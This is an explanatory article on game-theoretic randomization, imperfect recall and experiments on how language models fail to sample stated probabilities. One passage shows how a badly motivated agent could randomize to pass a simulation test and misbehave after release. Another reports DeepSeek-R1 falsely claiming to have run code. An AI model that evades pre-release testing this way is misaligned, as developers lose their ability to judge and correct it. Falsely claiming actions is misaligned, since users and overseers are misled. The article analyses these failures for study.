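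Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, sort the replies to their puzzle. Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that the driver controls only his action at the exit where he is and must take his behavior at the other exit as given. Suppose he would exit there with probability one third. He then has a 0.6 chance of being at the first exit and a 0.4 chance of being at the second, so exiting now has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing yields 2 on average from the first exit and 1 from the second, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two payoffs are equal, so he has no reason to change his plan. Gilboa reaches the same plan by treating the driver as two separate agents. Lipman describes the alternative assumption, that the strategy chosen now will also apply later, which leads to an exit probability of 5/9.

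Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the plan made at the bar is the right one to commit to, but they do not think this settles how the driver should reason on the road. They ask why he should treat a change of plan as a single event when he will face the same circumstances at the next exit.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and their co-authors express the disagreement in terms of two decision theories. Under *causal decision theory*, the driver's choice now does not affect his choice at the other exit. The researchers pair this theory with the long-run frequencies, which give the first exit a probability of 0.6. Under *evidential decision theory*, his choice now is evidence that he makes the same choice at every exit. They pair this theory with a rule that counts each complete journey once, however many exits it passes. Every journey passes at least one exit, so the expected payoff is 4p − 3p², as it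 was at the bar. Both pairings support exiting with probability one third. The 5/9 answer combines the long-run frequencies with control over the later exit.

The best plan made in advance always passes both tests, but worse plans can pass them too. Suppose the courier faces no adversary and earns 2 for going south twice, 1 for going north twice and nothing otherwise. If it always goes north, switching on one leg alone would reduce its earnings from 1 to 0, so it never sees a reason to switch. Piccione and Rubinstein give a similar example of a player that forgets its first move and can get stuck with the worse plan.

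An agent that reasons afresh in every call could also go wrong when it breaks ties. Aumann, Hart and Perry's argument leaves the driver indifferent between exiting and continuing. A model that follows the argument correctly but always breaks the tie by exiting earns 0, even with no opponent to exploit it.

### Testing agents that forget

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first benchmark for decision problems of this kind, designed partly with AI agents in mind. One group of problems involves testing an agent in simulation. The test works only if the agent cannot tell the simulation from the real world, so the agent must also forget whether it has been through a simulation before.

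The driver's payoffs can describe a badly motivated agent in such a test. Suppose the agent earns 0 if it misbehaves in the simulation, because the developers then withhold it, 4 if it behaves well in the simulation and misbehaves after release, and 1 if it behaves well both times. An agent that always acts the same way in the same situation can't earn 4. An agent that samples its action each time, misbehaving with probability one third, has a two-in-nine chance of passing the test and then misbehaving after release. Passing one test is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior after release if the agent samples its actions.

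Other problems concern privacy. The researchers' example is a medical system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it has learned about unsuitable candidates.

Even with an accurate sampler, finding the best probabilities can be hard. The driver's problem takes one line of calculus, but the general problem is to maximize a polynomial in many variables, which is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Tewolde, Zhang and their co-authors compared optimization algorithms on 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that certifies the best solution when it finishes, failed on all but tiny problems. *Regret matching*, which shifts probability toward actions that would have scored higher, found probabilities that small adjustments could not easily improve, often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent. These tests ran solvers on game trees and did not involve language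 models.

### Writing the draw down

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no external memory aid. A language-model agent often has one, such as a file, a database or a line that the program adds to the next prompt. The courier's program can draw a road once, save the word "north" or "south", and include it in the second call. This restores the success rate of one half.

The courier needs only that one word, not its whole history. Piccione and Rubinstein make a similar point about an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still tell them whether to fire. If the software summarizes long conversations, the summary has to include the word. Anthropic lets developers write their own summarizing instructions, which could require this. The adversary must not see the word, because it could then guard that road and stop the courier every time.

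The driver needs a count of the exits he has passed. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that a player who knows how many actions it has taken cannot be absent-minded, because it can distinguish any two positions on the same path. With a count, the driver continues once, then exits and earns 4 without randomizing. Without a count, it would hurt him if a program randomly chose "exit" or "continue" before the trip and put the same word in both prompts, because he would again earn at most 1.

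Giving agents different labels can help even if the labels don't indicate who decides first. In Gilboa's version, each of two agents is equally likely to reach the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein note that if one always exits and the other always continues, they earn 2 on average. They get home half the time, when the one that continues comes first. Two copies of a language model could do this if their prompts gave them different names and roles.

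More memory can make outcomes worse. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* contains a game in which giving one player perfect recall leaves both players worse off. Saving only a random draw requires less memory than saving everything, and it can be compatible with a duty to forget. If the program makes the draw without using personal data, it can keep the result and delete the rest.

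## What an opponent gains from knowing the probabilities

The courier's saved word protects it only while the adversary cannot read it. The safety of any random choice depends in the same way on what the opponent knows when it moves. Let I stand for all of that knowledge, which may include the agent's earlier actions, its prompt and even its weights (the numbers that training has fixed in the model). A choice is safely random if, for every action a,

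P(a | I) = the equilibrium probability of a

Suppose an agent playing matching pennies always shows whichever side its prompt lists first, and a program shuffles the list before each round. To an opponent who sees only the pennies, the agent's choices look like fair coin flips. An opponent who can also read the prompt wins every round. A player who alternates between heads and tails is also predictable, because the opponent knows the previous choice.

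Sampling noise could pass the test by accident, because the test does not depend on how the probabilities came about. Game theorists have long disagreed about whether a mixed strategy requires anyone to randomize on purpose.

### Does intention matter?

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) describes two views of mixed strategies. In the traditional view, players consciously randomize, and at an equilibrium each knows the others' mixtures but not the actions they produce. In the newer view, which the paper traces to the economist John Harsanyi and others, each player simply picks an action, and the "mixture" is what the other players believe about that pick.

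Two players' beliefs about each other can form a Nash equilibrium even if neither player randomizes. Suppose Odd and Even each know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know what the other believes. If Odd thinks Even might show heads, then heads must be a best response to Even's beliefs about Odd, because Odd knows those beliefs and knows that Even is rational. The same is true of every action that either player thinks the other might take, so the two sets of beliefs form a Nash equilibrium.

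On this view, the Gemma 4 replies that worked out the mixture and then argued for Top need not contain a mistake. Gibbard points out in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* that any other lottery over the same actions would be just as rational, which he finds strange. But once Column learns that the model always plays Top, Column no longer believes the probability of Top is one half, so the equilibrium in beliefs no longer holds.

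Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, criticize both the view that mixed strategies are beliefs and the view that they are deliberate random draws. They argue that the first view predicts little, because any best response to the beliefs is consistent with the theory. The second overlooks that people usually randomize to influence others. For example, a tax authority wants taxpayers to know its audit rate and cares what that rate is, whereas a player at a mixed equilibrium is indifferent to the probabilities it uses.

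They also discuss a third reading, in which each action depends on private information that doesn't affect the payoffs. Their example is a manager whose decisions depend on what he eats for breakfast. If his diet or the price of eggs changes, so do the frequencies of his decisions, and the equilibrium breaks down. An agent whose choice depends on the wording of its prompt has much the same problem.

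Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, holds that an equilibrium strategy includes both a plan and the considerations that make it optimal. Sampling noise that happened to match an equilibrium mixture would supply only the plan. An opponent in the current game could not profit from the difference, but if the payoffs changed, nothing would make the noise change with them.

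A player has a positive reason to randomize if there is a small risk that the opponent will find out its probabilities. Suppose Odd normally tosses a fair coin, but in one round out of a hundred finds out Even's probabilities and best-responds. If Even shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is −0.01 × |2p − 1| pennies a round. This is highest when p is one half, so Even is no longer indifferent to the choice of p. In *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, Reny and Robson build a general theory on this kind of risk, in which players differ in how likely they think the opponent is to find out their mixed strategy. Reny and Robson interpret an equilibrium mixture as partly deliberate randomization.

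### The distribution and the draw

Knowing a player's probabilities is different from knowing its next action. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study a player, Alice, who can pay to analyze the robot that will act for her opponent, Bob. She learns the robot's probabilities in *mixed-strategy simulation* and the action it will actually take in *pure-strategy simulation*.

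Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and Bob's robot picks each action with probability one third. Alice gains nothing from learning these probabilities, but she can win every time if she learns the draw before she plays. Now suppose Bob has three robots, each of which always plays a different action, and he sends one at random. Each action is still played a third of the time, but now even the probabilities of the robot he sent reveal its action, because Bob made the random choice before Alice examined the robot.

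For a language-model agent, the two kinds of knowledge come from different places.

| What the opponent has | What it can work out |
|---|---|
| A record of past actions | An estimate of the probabilities |
| Weights, prompt and sampling settings | The probabilities |
| All of these and the seed | The action, if the computation repeats exactly |
| The agent's reasoning for this round | Often the action |

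If the agent answers with a single token, one run of the model gives the opponent the exact probabilities. If the agent reasons first, there are too many possible texts to compute the probabilities exactly, but the opponent can estimate them by running a copy of the model many times and counting the answers. If the agent uses a commercial model, the opponent may not need the weights, because anyone can query the model and a good guess at the prompt may be enough.

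The case in the last row resembles Bob's three robots because, when the reasoning determines the choice, each possible stretch of reasoning acts like a robot with one action. The earlier agent wrote one word before answering. An opponent who saw that word would know whether the chance of Top was 90 percent or 50 percent, rather than knowing only the overall chance of 78 percent.

In experiments where models could request random numbers, Foster computed each number from a master seed, an identifier for the decision and the position of the request. The models never saw the seeds, and Foster could later replay every draw to check the records. An opponent who had the same information in advance could also have replayed the draws and used them against the agent, however good the agent's probabilities were.

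### Exploitability

A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more an opponent can earn by best responding to it than the opponent would earn at equilibrium. The opponent knows the probabilities but not the draw. In ordinary matching pennies, a player who shows heads with probability p has an exploitability of |2p − 1| pennies a round, which is 0.2 at 60 percent and zero at one half. Moving toward an even split always lowers exploitability in this game because the equilibrium mixture is even.

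Uneven prizes change this. Suppose Even wins 3 pennies from Odd if both show heads, wins 1 if both show tails, and loses 2 if they differ. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so the game is *zero-sum*. If Even shows heads with probability p, it expects

3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 when Odd shows heads

−2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p when Odd shows tails

If Odd knows p, it will choose whichever option is worse for Even, so Even can guarantee only the lower of the two values. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the guarantee is highest where they are equal, at p = 3/8, where both are −1/8.

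| Even's strategy | Payoff if Odd shows heads | Payoff if Odd shows tails | Guaranteed payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 3 | −2 | −2 | 15/8 |
| Always tails | −2 | 1 | −2 | 15/8 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 3/8 |
| Heads with probability 3/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |

An Even who always shows tails would do better to show heads some of the time. Each extra percentage point of heads raises the guarantee by 0.05 pennies until heads reaches 37.5 percent, and each point after that lowers it by 0.03. A fair coin is much better than either pure strategy, but against an opponent who knows the odds it still loses four times as much as the equilibrium mixture.

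Foster measured something close to exploitability in the lopsided game with the adjustable prize, where the opponent did not know the model's probabilities. For each prompt, Foster used half of the model's replies to pick the opponent's best action and scored that action on the other half, so that chance patterns in the first half could not inflate the result. When the models reasoned and had no tool for drawing random numbers, the opponent earned between 16 percent (against Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 56 percent (against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) more than its equilibrium payoff. For the three commercial models, Foster picked the opponent's action using only five replies to each prompt.

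An opponent who knew the exact probabilities could do better than one who had to estimate them. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 with a random number tool, an opponent fitted to past replies made no clear gain. But Foster's bounds for an opponent who knew the probabilities ran from 0 to 14 percent, so the data could not rule out a weakness that such an opponent could exploit.

Foster's game is not zero-sum, so the opponent's gain is a poor measure of the player's loss. When k = 8 and Column always plays Right, Row's best response is Bottom, which pays 2 base prizes instead of the equilibrium 1.875, a gain of less than 7 percent. Column's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1, a loss of a third. If Column always plays Left, Row can earn 8, more than four times its equilibrium payoff, but Column again gets 1.

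Outside zero-sum games, a player may even want the opponent to know its probabilities. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which Alice decides whether to lend money to Bob's robot. If the robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains it. If she walks out, both get nothing. Walking out is her only equilibrium choice if she can't inspect the robot.

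Bob would like Alice to know the probability that the robot cooperates, but not the outcome of the draw. If that probability is 5/6, Alice is indifferent between lending and walking out, because her expected gain (5/6 × $20,000) equals her expected loss (1/6 × $100,000). If she knows the probability and still lends, Bob expects about $33,000, which is more than the $20,000 he would get from a robot that always cooperated. If she also knew the draw, she would walk out whenever the robot was about to defect, and his expected gain would drop to about $17,000.

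His advantage makes the arrangement fail if inspection costs Alice anything. She makes nothing on average from lending to such a robot, so she cannot recover the cost and has no reason to inspect it. Kovařík and colleagues conclude that letting her learn the probabilities does not help in this game, but letting her learn the result of the draw can leave both players better off. They find other games where knowing only the probabilities helps, including one in which Alice can also lend on safer, less profitable terms.

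### The temperature that would hit the target

Someone who knows the equilibrium mixture might try to reach it by adjusting the temperature. For a choice between two tokens, the odds of the favored one are exp(gap / T). Setting this equal to the target odds and taking logarithms gives

T = gap / ln(target odds)

The gap here is the favored token's logit minus the other's, and the target odds are the favored token's target probability divided by the other's.

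In the uneven game, Even should show tails with probability 5/8 and heads with probability 3/8, so the target odds of tails are 5/3. If the model's logit for tails is 2 higher than its logit for heads, a temperature of 2 / ln(5/3), or about 3.9, produces those odds. The table shows Even's guaranteed payoff at other settings.

| Temperature | Probability of heads | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
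| 0 | 0% | −2.00 |
| 1 | 12% | −1.40 |
| 2 | 27% | −0.66 |
| 3.9 | 37% | −0.13 |
| 10 | 45% | −0.35 |
| Without limit | 50% | −0.50 |

If the logit for heads is higher by 2 instead, the formula gives a temperature of −3.9. A negative temperature would reverse the model's ranking of the tokens, and ordinary sampling settings do not allow one. Raising the temperature still reduces Even's losses, but heads remains more likely than tails, so Even's guarantee never reaches the −0.50 that a fair coin guarantees.

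No finite temperature can make two actions equally likely unless their logits are already equal, because the log-odds are the gap between the logits divided by the temperature, and even odds require that to be zero. With three actions, one temperature has to set two ratios at once, which works only if the logits already have the right relative spacing.

The formula often gives temperatures that nobody can use. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) calculate in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that turning a logit gap of 14 into a 70-30 split would take a temperature near 17, but the interface they used allows a maximum of 2.

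Raising the temperature also soon makes the text unusable, because it raises the probability of every token other than the two answers. Foster stopped raising the temperature once fewer than 95 percent of a model's immediate answers were valid. Nemotron failed this check at 1.25, Qwen3.8 at 1.5 and Gemma 4 at 2. A developer who runs the model could block all tokens except the two answers and raise the temperature only for that choice, but would still need to know the gap between them for every prompt.

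Raising the temperature can also move play further from the target. With k = 8, Column should play Left 12.5 percent of the time. When Foster raised the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5, the share of Left in Gemma 4's immediate answers rose from 28.1 to 31.7 percent.

If the agent reasons before it answers, the formula has no fixed gap to use, because the temperature also changes which arguments the model writes. Even in the simplest case, whoever sets the temperature must already have solved the game. The sampler would then be carrying out a deliberate mixture that this person had chosen.

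### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists have a theory of noisy players that looks very much like token sampling. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced *quantal response equilibrium* in 1995 for people who usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In its most common form,

P(a) = exp(λ × expected payoff of a) / Σ_b exp(λ × expected payoff of b)

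where the sum runs over all of the player's actions. This is the softmax again, with expected payoffs in place of logits and 1/λ in place of the temperature. When λ is zero, players choose evenly among all their actions. As λ grows, they come closer to best-responding.

In equilibrium, the two players' probabilities must be consistent with each other, because each player's expected payoffs depend on the other's mistakes. A sampler does not impose this condition. In the uneven game with λ = 1, the condition is met when Even shows heads 45 percent of the time and Odd 35 percent. With λ = 10, the figures are 38 and 37 percent, close to the Nash equilibrium of 37.5 percent for both.

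Quantal response theory can describe people better than Nash equilibrium does. In a card game that Barry O'Neill tested in 1987, Nash equilibrium predicts that players will choose one of the cards 20 percent of the time. They chose it 22.1 percent of the time, which is closer to the quantal response prediction of 21.3 percent, according to *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)*, a set of study-group slides.

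An opponent who knows the probabilities can exploit a player who mixes according to a quantal response equilibrium. An Even player who shows heads 45 percent of the time does fairly well against an Odd player who also makes mistakes, but an Odd player who knows the probabilities and makes no mistakes earns about 0.23 pennies a round more than Odd's Nash payoff.

There is also little reason to think a model's logits are expected payoffs. If they were, multiplying every prize by ten would have the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, and choices would normally move toward the better action. Foster found that a tenfold increase in the base prize changed each model's average share by at most 4.4 percentage points. This doesn't rule out a model that responds to relative prizes, or one whose λ is so extreme that further changes hardly matter. Foster also notes that people in similar games are not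 very sensitive to the size of the stakes. Still, the match between the two formulas is not evidence that sampling noise follows the logic of the theory.

### How many rounds an opponent needs

An opponent who knows neither the weights nor the prompt has to learn from past play. Suppose an agent in ordinary matching pennies shows one side 60 percent of the time, and the opponent doesn't know which side. The opponent watches n rounds and then bets on the side it has seen more often.

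If the favored side is heads, the bet is wrong only if heads came up in half the rounds or fewer, at least 0.1 below its true probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits the chance of a shortfall of ε or more to

exp(−2nε²)

With ε = 0.1, this bound is exp(−0.02n), which falls to 1 percent when n = ln(100) / 0.02, or about 230. The opponent has therefore picked the right side with at least 99 percent confidence after about 230 rounds. The bound is conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 130.

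The opponent only needs to guess which side the agent favors, which could take less data than proving that the coin is unfair. It can act on weak evidence because betting on either side loses nothing on average if the agent's play is fair. Even after one observation, the side it saw is the favored one with probability 0.6, so betting on that side earns an average of 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.04 pennies a round.

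The number of rounds an opponent needs to detect a bias grows with the inverse square of the bias. At the same level of confidence, an opponent needs only 16 rounds to detect that an agent favors heads if it shows heads 88 percent of the time. Detecting a 51-49 split takes about 23,000 rounds, and exploiting it then earns just 0.02 pennies a round. In the uneven game, ε is the distance from 3/8, the probability at which Odd's best response changes, so Odd needs about 148 rounds to learn how to exploit an agent that flips a fair coin.

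These figures assume independent draws with stable probabilities. A new model version or a reworded prompt could change the bias and make the opponent's records useless. Being new to an opponent doesn't protect the agent in this way, because copies of a model with the same prompt and settings have the same probabilities. An opponent could collect its 230 observations from 230 different customers' agents and use them against the next one. Foster warns that the more widely a model is adopted, the more such data there will be, but leaves open whether opponents outside the laboratory will learn to use it.

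## Experiments that ask models to follow stated probabilities

An opponent can exploit an agent that chooses the wrong probabilities or fails to follow the right ones. Some experiments isolate the second fault by leaving out the opponent and telling the model which probabilities to follow. A typical prompt tells the model to answer "1" with probability 0.3 and "0" with probability 0.7. Researchers send the prompt many times and count the answers. Because the model doesn't have to choose the probabilities, a wrong count means it failed to follow them.

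The answers can have a *frequency error*, where they come out in the wrong proportions, or *serial dependence*, where earlier answers help to predict later ones. An agent that simulates a fair coin by alternating between heads and tails has no frequency error, but each answer fully determines the next. If every answer comes from a new conversation, the model cannot react to its earlier answers, so only the frequencies can be wrong. To look for serial dependence, researchers show the model its past answers or ask for many answers in one reply.

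### One answer per conversation

Early tests often asked for a random number without stating any probabilities. The largest, *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025), made 75,600 separate requests to six models, in seven languages and at six temperatures. The models often repeated the same few numbers. DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning was visible, proposed running a Python function in more than 60 percent of its replies. It could not run code, but in many of those replies it claimed to have done so. It is somewhat unclear what went wrong in these tests, because a request for "a random number" doesn't strictly ask for equal probabilities.

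In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each value of p. An accurate model's share of 1s would be close to p, but Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never answered "1" when p was below 0.5 and almost always did when p was above it. When asked to answer "1" with 45 percent probability, it did so in 2 of 100 calls. Chance cannot explain this, since an accurate sampler's count would typically differ from 45 by only about 5. Seven other models showed the same abrupt switch near p = 0.5.

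Yang and Zhang first suspected that the temperature was too low, but the curve barely changed when they raised it from the default of 1 to the maximum of 2. If a single token draw had produced the 2 percent, doubling the temperature would have raised it to about 12.5 percent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro always reasons before it answers, and its reasoning had probably already determined that the answer would be "0".

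A model that always gives the likelier answer needs another way to choose when two answers are equally likely. To identify it, Yang and Zhang replaced the digits with 11 pairs of words and set both probabilities to 50 percent. Averaged over both listing orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98 percent of the time. With "cat" and "dog", it mostly chose whichever word the prompt listed first. These preferences disappeared when the researchers lowered the first word's probability to 49 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro then never chose the first word of any pair, including "sun".

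The step is less clear-cut with three options. Yang and Zhang fixed the probability of "1" at 40 percent and divided the rest between "0" and "2". When the target for "2" was 10 percent, "0" had the highest target, at 50 percent, but its share of the answers ranged from none to all across five models. Always picking the likeliest option therefore describes the two-option results well but is not a general rule.

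Other groups have found much the same thing with different prompts. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions, making 1,000 separate calls for each. One was a coin that should give a 1 with probability 0.7. A model that always answered "1" would miss by about 0.3, and six of the 11 models missed by 0.31 or 0.32. The error can slightly exceed 0.3 because the researchers compared the answers with a random reference sample, which had its own sampling error. One model passed a statistical test on the coin but failed on the other 14 distributions. The other ten failed on all 15. Foster also found that models given unequal targets usually chose the likelier action, especially when they reasoned first.

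Models can also make an unlikely outcome too likely. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005. A model that always chose the more likely side would give heads a probability of zero, but this one gave it 0.678. This number comes directly from the model's output probabilities, so sampling noise cannot explain it. The same model could usually name the distribution and its parameters correctly, which suggests that it had not simply misread the prompt.

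Stating a target probability can also make a model less random. Jang and colleagues measured the gap between the top two logits with and without an instruction to answer in a 70-30 ratio. The instruction widened the gap from 6.5 to 14.75, but a 70-30 split at temperature 1 requires a gap of about 0.85.

These errors also occur in practical tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to each write 1,000 medical exam questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6 percent of the correct answers at C and 4.5 percent at A, so a student who knew no medicine could have scored about 55 percent by always answering C.

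### Larger samples and other settings

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) used targets more complex than a coin flip, which has only one probability to get right. The targets included a random digit from 0 to 9, a random number between 0 and 1, and a number from a bell curve. The researchers drew 1,024 samples for each target, one per call, from models in the Gemini and Qwen3 families.

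Gu and colleagues compared the samples with the targets using *goodness-of-fit tests*. These tests give a p-value, the probability that an accurate sampler would produce a mismatch at least as large as the observed one. Researchers commonly reject a sampler if the p-value is below 0.05. All 12 p-values that Gu and colleagues tabulated, for four models and three distributions, were below 10⁻⁴¹. The models described the distributions correctly in their reasoning but repeatedly produced certain numbers, such as 7 and 42. Larger and newer models also failed.

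A tiny p-value shows that there is an error but doesn't measure its size. A coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time will usually fail a test for fairness over 1,024 flips, but an opponent who exploits that bias in ordinary matching pennies gains only 0.1 pennies a round on average. The sampled frequencies, which Gu and colleagues also plotted, are a better guide to the size of the error.

The order of the options also mattered. When Gu and colleagues asked for a uniform choice among "left, right, up, down, fire", the model favored "up", the third option. When they listed the same words as "up, down, left, right, fire", it favored "left" and "right", the third and fourth options. Reordering the options in an agent's prompt could therefore change its supposedly random moves, even though the target probabilities stay the same.

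Gu and colleagues next tried to correct the frequencies by changing the sampling settings. They tested seven temperatures from 0 to 2, eight top-p values from 0.1 to 1, and several top-k settings, including no top-k limit. For uniform targets, the p-values stayed close to zero. For the bell curve, the highest p-value was 7 × 10⁻⁸, at temperature 1.8. At temperatures from 2.5 to 10, the samples still failed the tests, and the models often didn't put a number in the required box and gave extreme values more often.

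In this sweep, the researchers changed one setting at a time and left the others at their recommended values, which for Qwen3 were a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20. These filters may remove some rare answers even when a high temperature makes those answers more likely. This limitation probably doesn't explain the failure, since Foster switched off both filters for the open-weight models and still found no temperature that matched the stated probabilities.

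Turning off the reasoning did not help either. Without it, Qwen3-8B answered "42" every time it had to choose a number from 1 to 100. Reasoning brought more variety, but not through a proper draw. In one published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning summary describes an imaginary random number generator that produces a 3, but the model then answered "8". Coronado-Blázquez also found that DeepSeek-R1's final number often differed from the one its reasoning had seemed to choose. So reasoning does not always determine the answer, at least in tasks where no answer is better than another, but the remaining noise has no evident connection to the target.

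### Many answers in one context

A model that can see its earlier answers can correct its frequencies. If it has said "0" too often, it can say "1" next. This can make the totals look right, but it also makes each answer depend on the ones before it.

Yang and Zhang saw this happen when they asked for two answers in one reply. The first answer followed the familiar step. The share of 1s among the second answers rose to nearly 100 percent at p = 0.49, then fell to almost zero just above 0.5. This pattern makes sense if the second answer corrects for the first. At p = 0.49 the model says "0" and then "1", and just above 0.5 it says "1" and then "0". The share of 1s across both answers is about right, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict both answers.

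Yang and Zhang measured how step-like a curve is by multiplying the area between the curve and the diagonal by four. A perfect step scores 1 and accurate sampling scores 0. The average over all the answers in a reply improved as replies grew longer, but simple rounding would also have improved it. If a model asked for D answers always wrote the whole number of 1s closest to D × p, without any randomness, its average curve would be a staircase with D small steps, and its score would be 1/D.

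| Answers per reply | Score of pure rounding | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.501 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.246 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.138 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than rounding when there were three answers and somewhat worse when there were ten. Most of its improvement could therefore come from filling a quota rather than from better sampling.

Yang and Zhang asked five models for 1,000 batches of ten 0s and 1s, with a 0.15 probability of a 1 for each answer. The number of 1s varied less between batches than it would with independent draws, which would produce exactly one 1 in about 35 percent of batches, none in 20 percent and three or more in 18 percent. Most of the models wrote exactly one 1 in the great majority of batches, while Qwen 3 wrote none in about 99 percent.

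Keeping only the last answer from such a batch does not give the user a fair draw, because the ninth and tenth answers, taken on their own, were still far from the diagonal. Picking one answer at random from the batch fails too when the batch has a single 1, because the user then gets a 1 in 10 percent of cases instead of the stated 15 percent. The randomness would also come from the user's pick, not from the model.

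As early as 2023, *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* reported that coin sequences from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 roughly followed the stated probability of tails but varied less than independent flips would. GPT-4's sequences varied even less than GPT-3.5's.

A test of frequencies cannot detect this problem. Zhao and colleagues also asked their models for 1,000 samples in a single reply, and the results looked much better than those from separate calls. The best model passed on 40 percent of the distributions, and the largest miss on the 0.7 coin fell to 0.16. But the tests compare the values with the target and ignore their order, so a reply with 700 ones followed by 300 zeros would pass the coin test.

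Gu and colleagues did examine the order of the answers, by measuring *autocorrelation*, the correlation between each answer and the one a fixed number of places earlier, which is close to zero for independent draws. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for random digits in four ways.

| What the model could see | Frequencies | Order |
|---|---|---|
| None of its earlier answers | Strong favorites | Independent |
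| Only its last answer | Strong favorites | Jumps between 7 and the digits 1 and 2 |
| All its earlier answers | Close to even | Avoids recent digits |
| The batch it was writing | Close to even in some runs | Repeats every ten digits in one run |

Showing the model all its earlier answers worked best, although it failed on the bell curve. The remaining dependence between answers looks mild on average but can be severe in places. One of the prompts that Gu and colleagues reproduce lists the digits the model had already given. The first ten entries contain every digit from 0 to 9 exactly once, and so do the next ten, in a different order. Ten independent draws would include every digit about once in 2,800 attempts. An opponent who recognized the pattern could predict the tenth digit of each block with certainty and would have a 50% chance of guessing the ninth. The pattern weakens later in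 the sequence, but it could not have been detected from the digit counts. The model's reasoning correctly described the earlier digits as irrelevant, but the model still tended to avoid them.

Models also often wrote the wrong number of values when asked for a batch of 1,024. Across repeated runs, the first value in a batch did not follow the target distribution, and for the bell curve it always fell within a very small range. Separate calls have the same problem, because the first value in a reply has no earlier values to balance.

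Van Koevering and Kleinberg measured how predictable coin-flip sequences are. They trained a simple statistical model to forecast the eighth flip from the previous seven and scored it by its average squared error. Always forecasting a 50 percent chance of heads gives an error of 0.25, and no forecast can do better on a fair coin. For sequences written by people, the best achievable error is slightly above 0.24. Most of the language models produced sequences that were easier to predict than people's, and raising the temperature seldom made them as unpredictable as a fair coin.

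The main reason was too much alternation. Eight fair flips contain an average of 3.5 changes between heads and tails, but most of the models averaged about five, even at higher temperatures. In matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a change against such a model would win about 71 percent of the rounds and earn an average of 0.43 pennies a round, even if heads and tails were equally common. Llama 3 also began 97 percent of its sequences with the same four flips (heads, tails, heads, heads).

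The amount of dependence also varied with details unrelated to chance. Llama 3 changed sides on 65 percent of flips when it wrote the letters with spaces between them, but on only 38 percent when it ran them together. Foster likewise found alternation and quota filling in newer models that could see their past choices.

### Targets the model has to work out

A test that gives the model its target probabilities cannot show whether the model would have chosen them by itself, or how much an opponent would gain from its errors. For example, if the model always chooses the likelier action, an opponent who knows this gains a lot in the uneven version of matching pennies but only a little in the lopsided game with k = 8.

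Yang and Zhang partly addressed the first question with prompts that implied a target probability without stating it. In one, a routine genetics problem, a short stretch of genetic code matches two genes, A and B, equally well, and the model must assign it to one of them. So far, 1,000 stretches have matched only A and 1,500 have matched only B, and the final totals should reflect how active each gene really is. The model should therefore choose A 40 percent of the time. All five models worked this out in their reasoning but almost never answered "A". When the researchers changed the counts to imply other probabilities, the responses again showed a step at one half.

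This result cleanly separates choosing a policy from carrying it out, because the models wrote down the correct policy and then failed to follow it. The failure would also distort the scientific results. If 500 ambiguous stretches all went to B, the measured share of A would fall from 40 percent to 33 percent.

Yang and Zhang next gave the models a version of matching pennies in which the model wins if the two players' choices match. The loser pays the winner $1.50 if the model picked heads and $1 if it picked tails. If the model picks heads with probability p, the opponent expects 1 − 2.5p dollars from heads and 2.5p − 1 from tails. These are equal at p = 0.4, so the model should pick heads 40 percent of the time. The researchers report that models could derive the correct probabilities but did not follow them. When the researchers varied the prizes, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again produced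 a step. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 produced more complicated curves that were also wrong.

The game prompt gives weaker evidence of an implementation failure than the coin prompt. The coin prompt tells the model to follow stated probabilities, so always giving the same answer disobeys it. The game prompt describes a one-time game and tells the model to pick heads or tails, so a model that derives the mixture and then picks tails has not broken any instruction.

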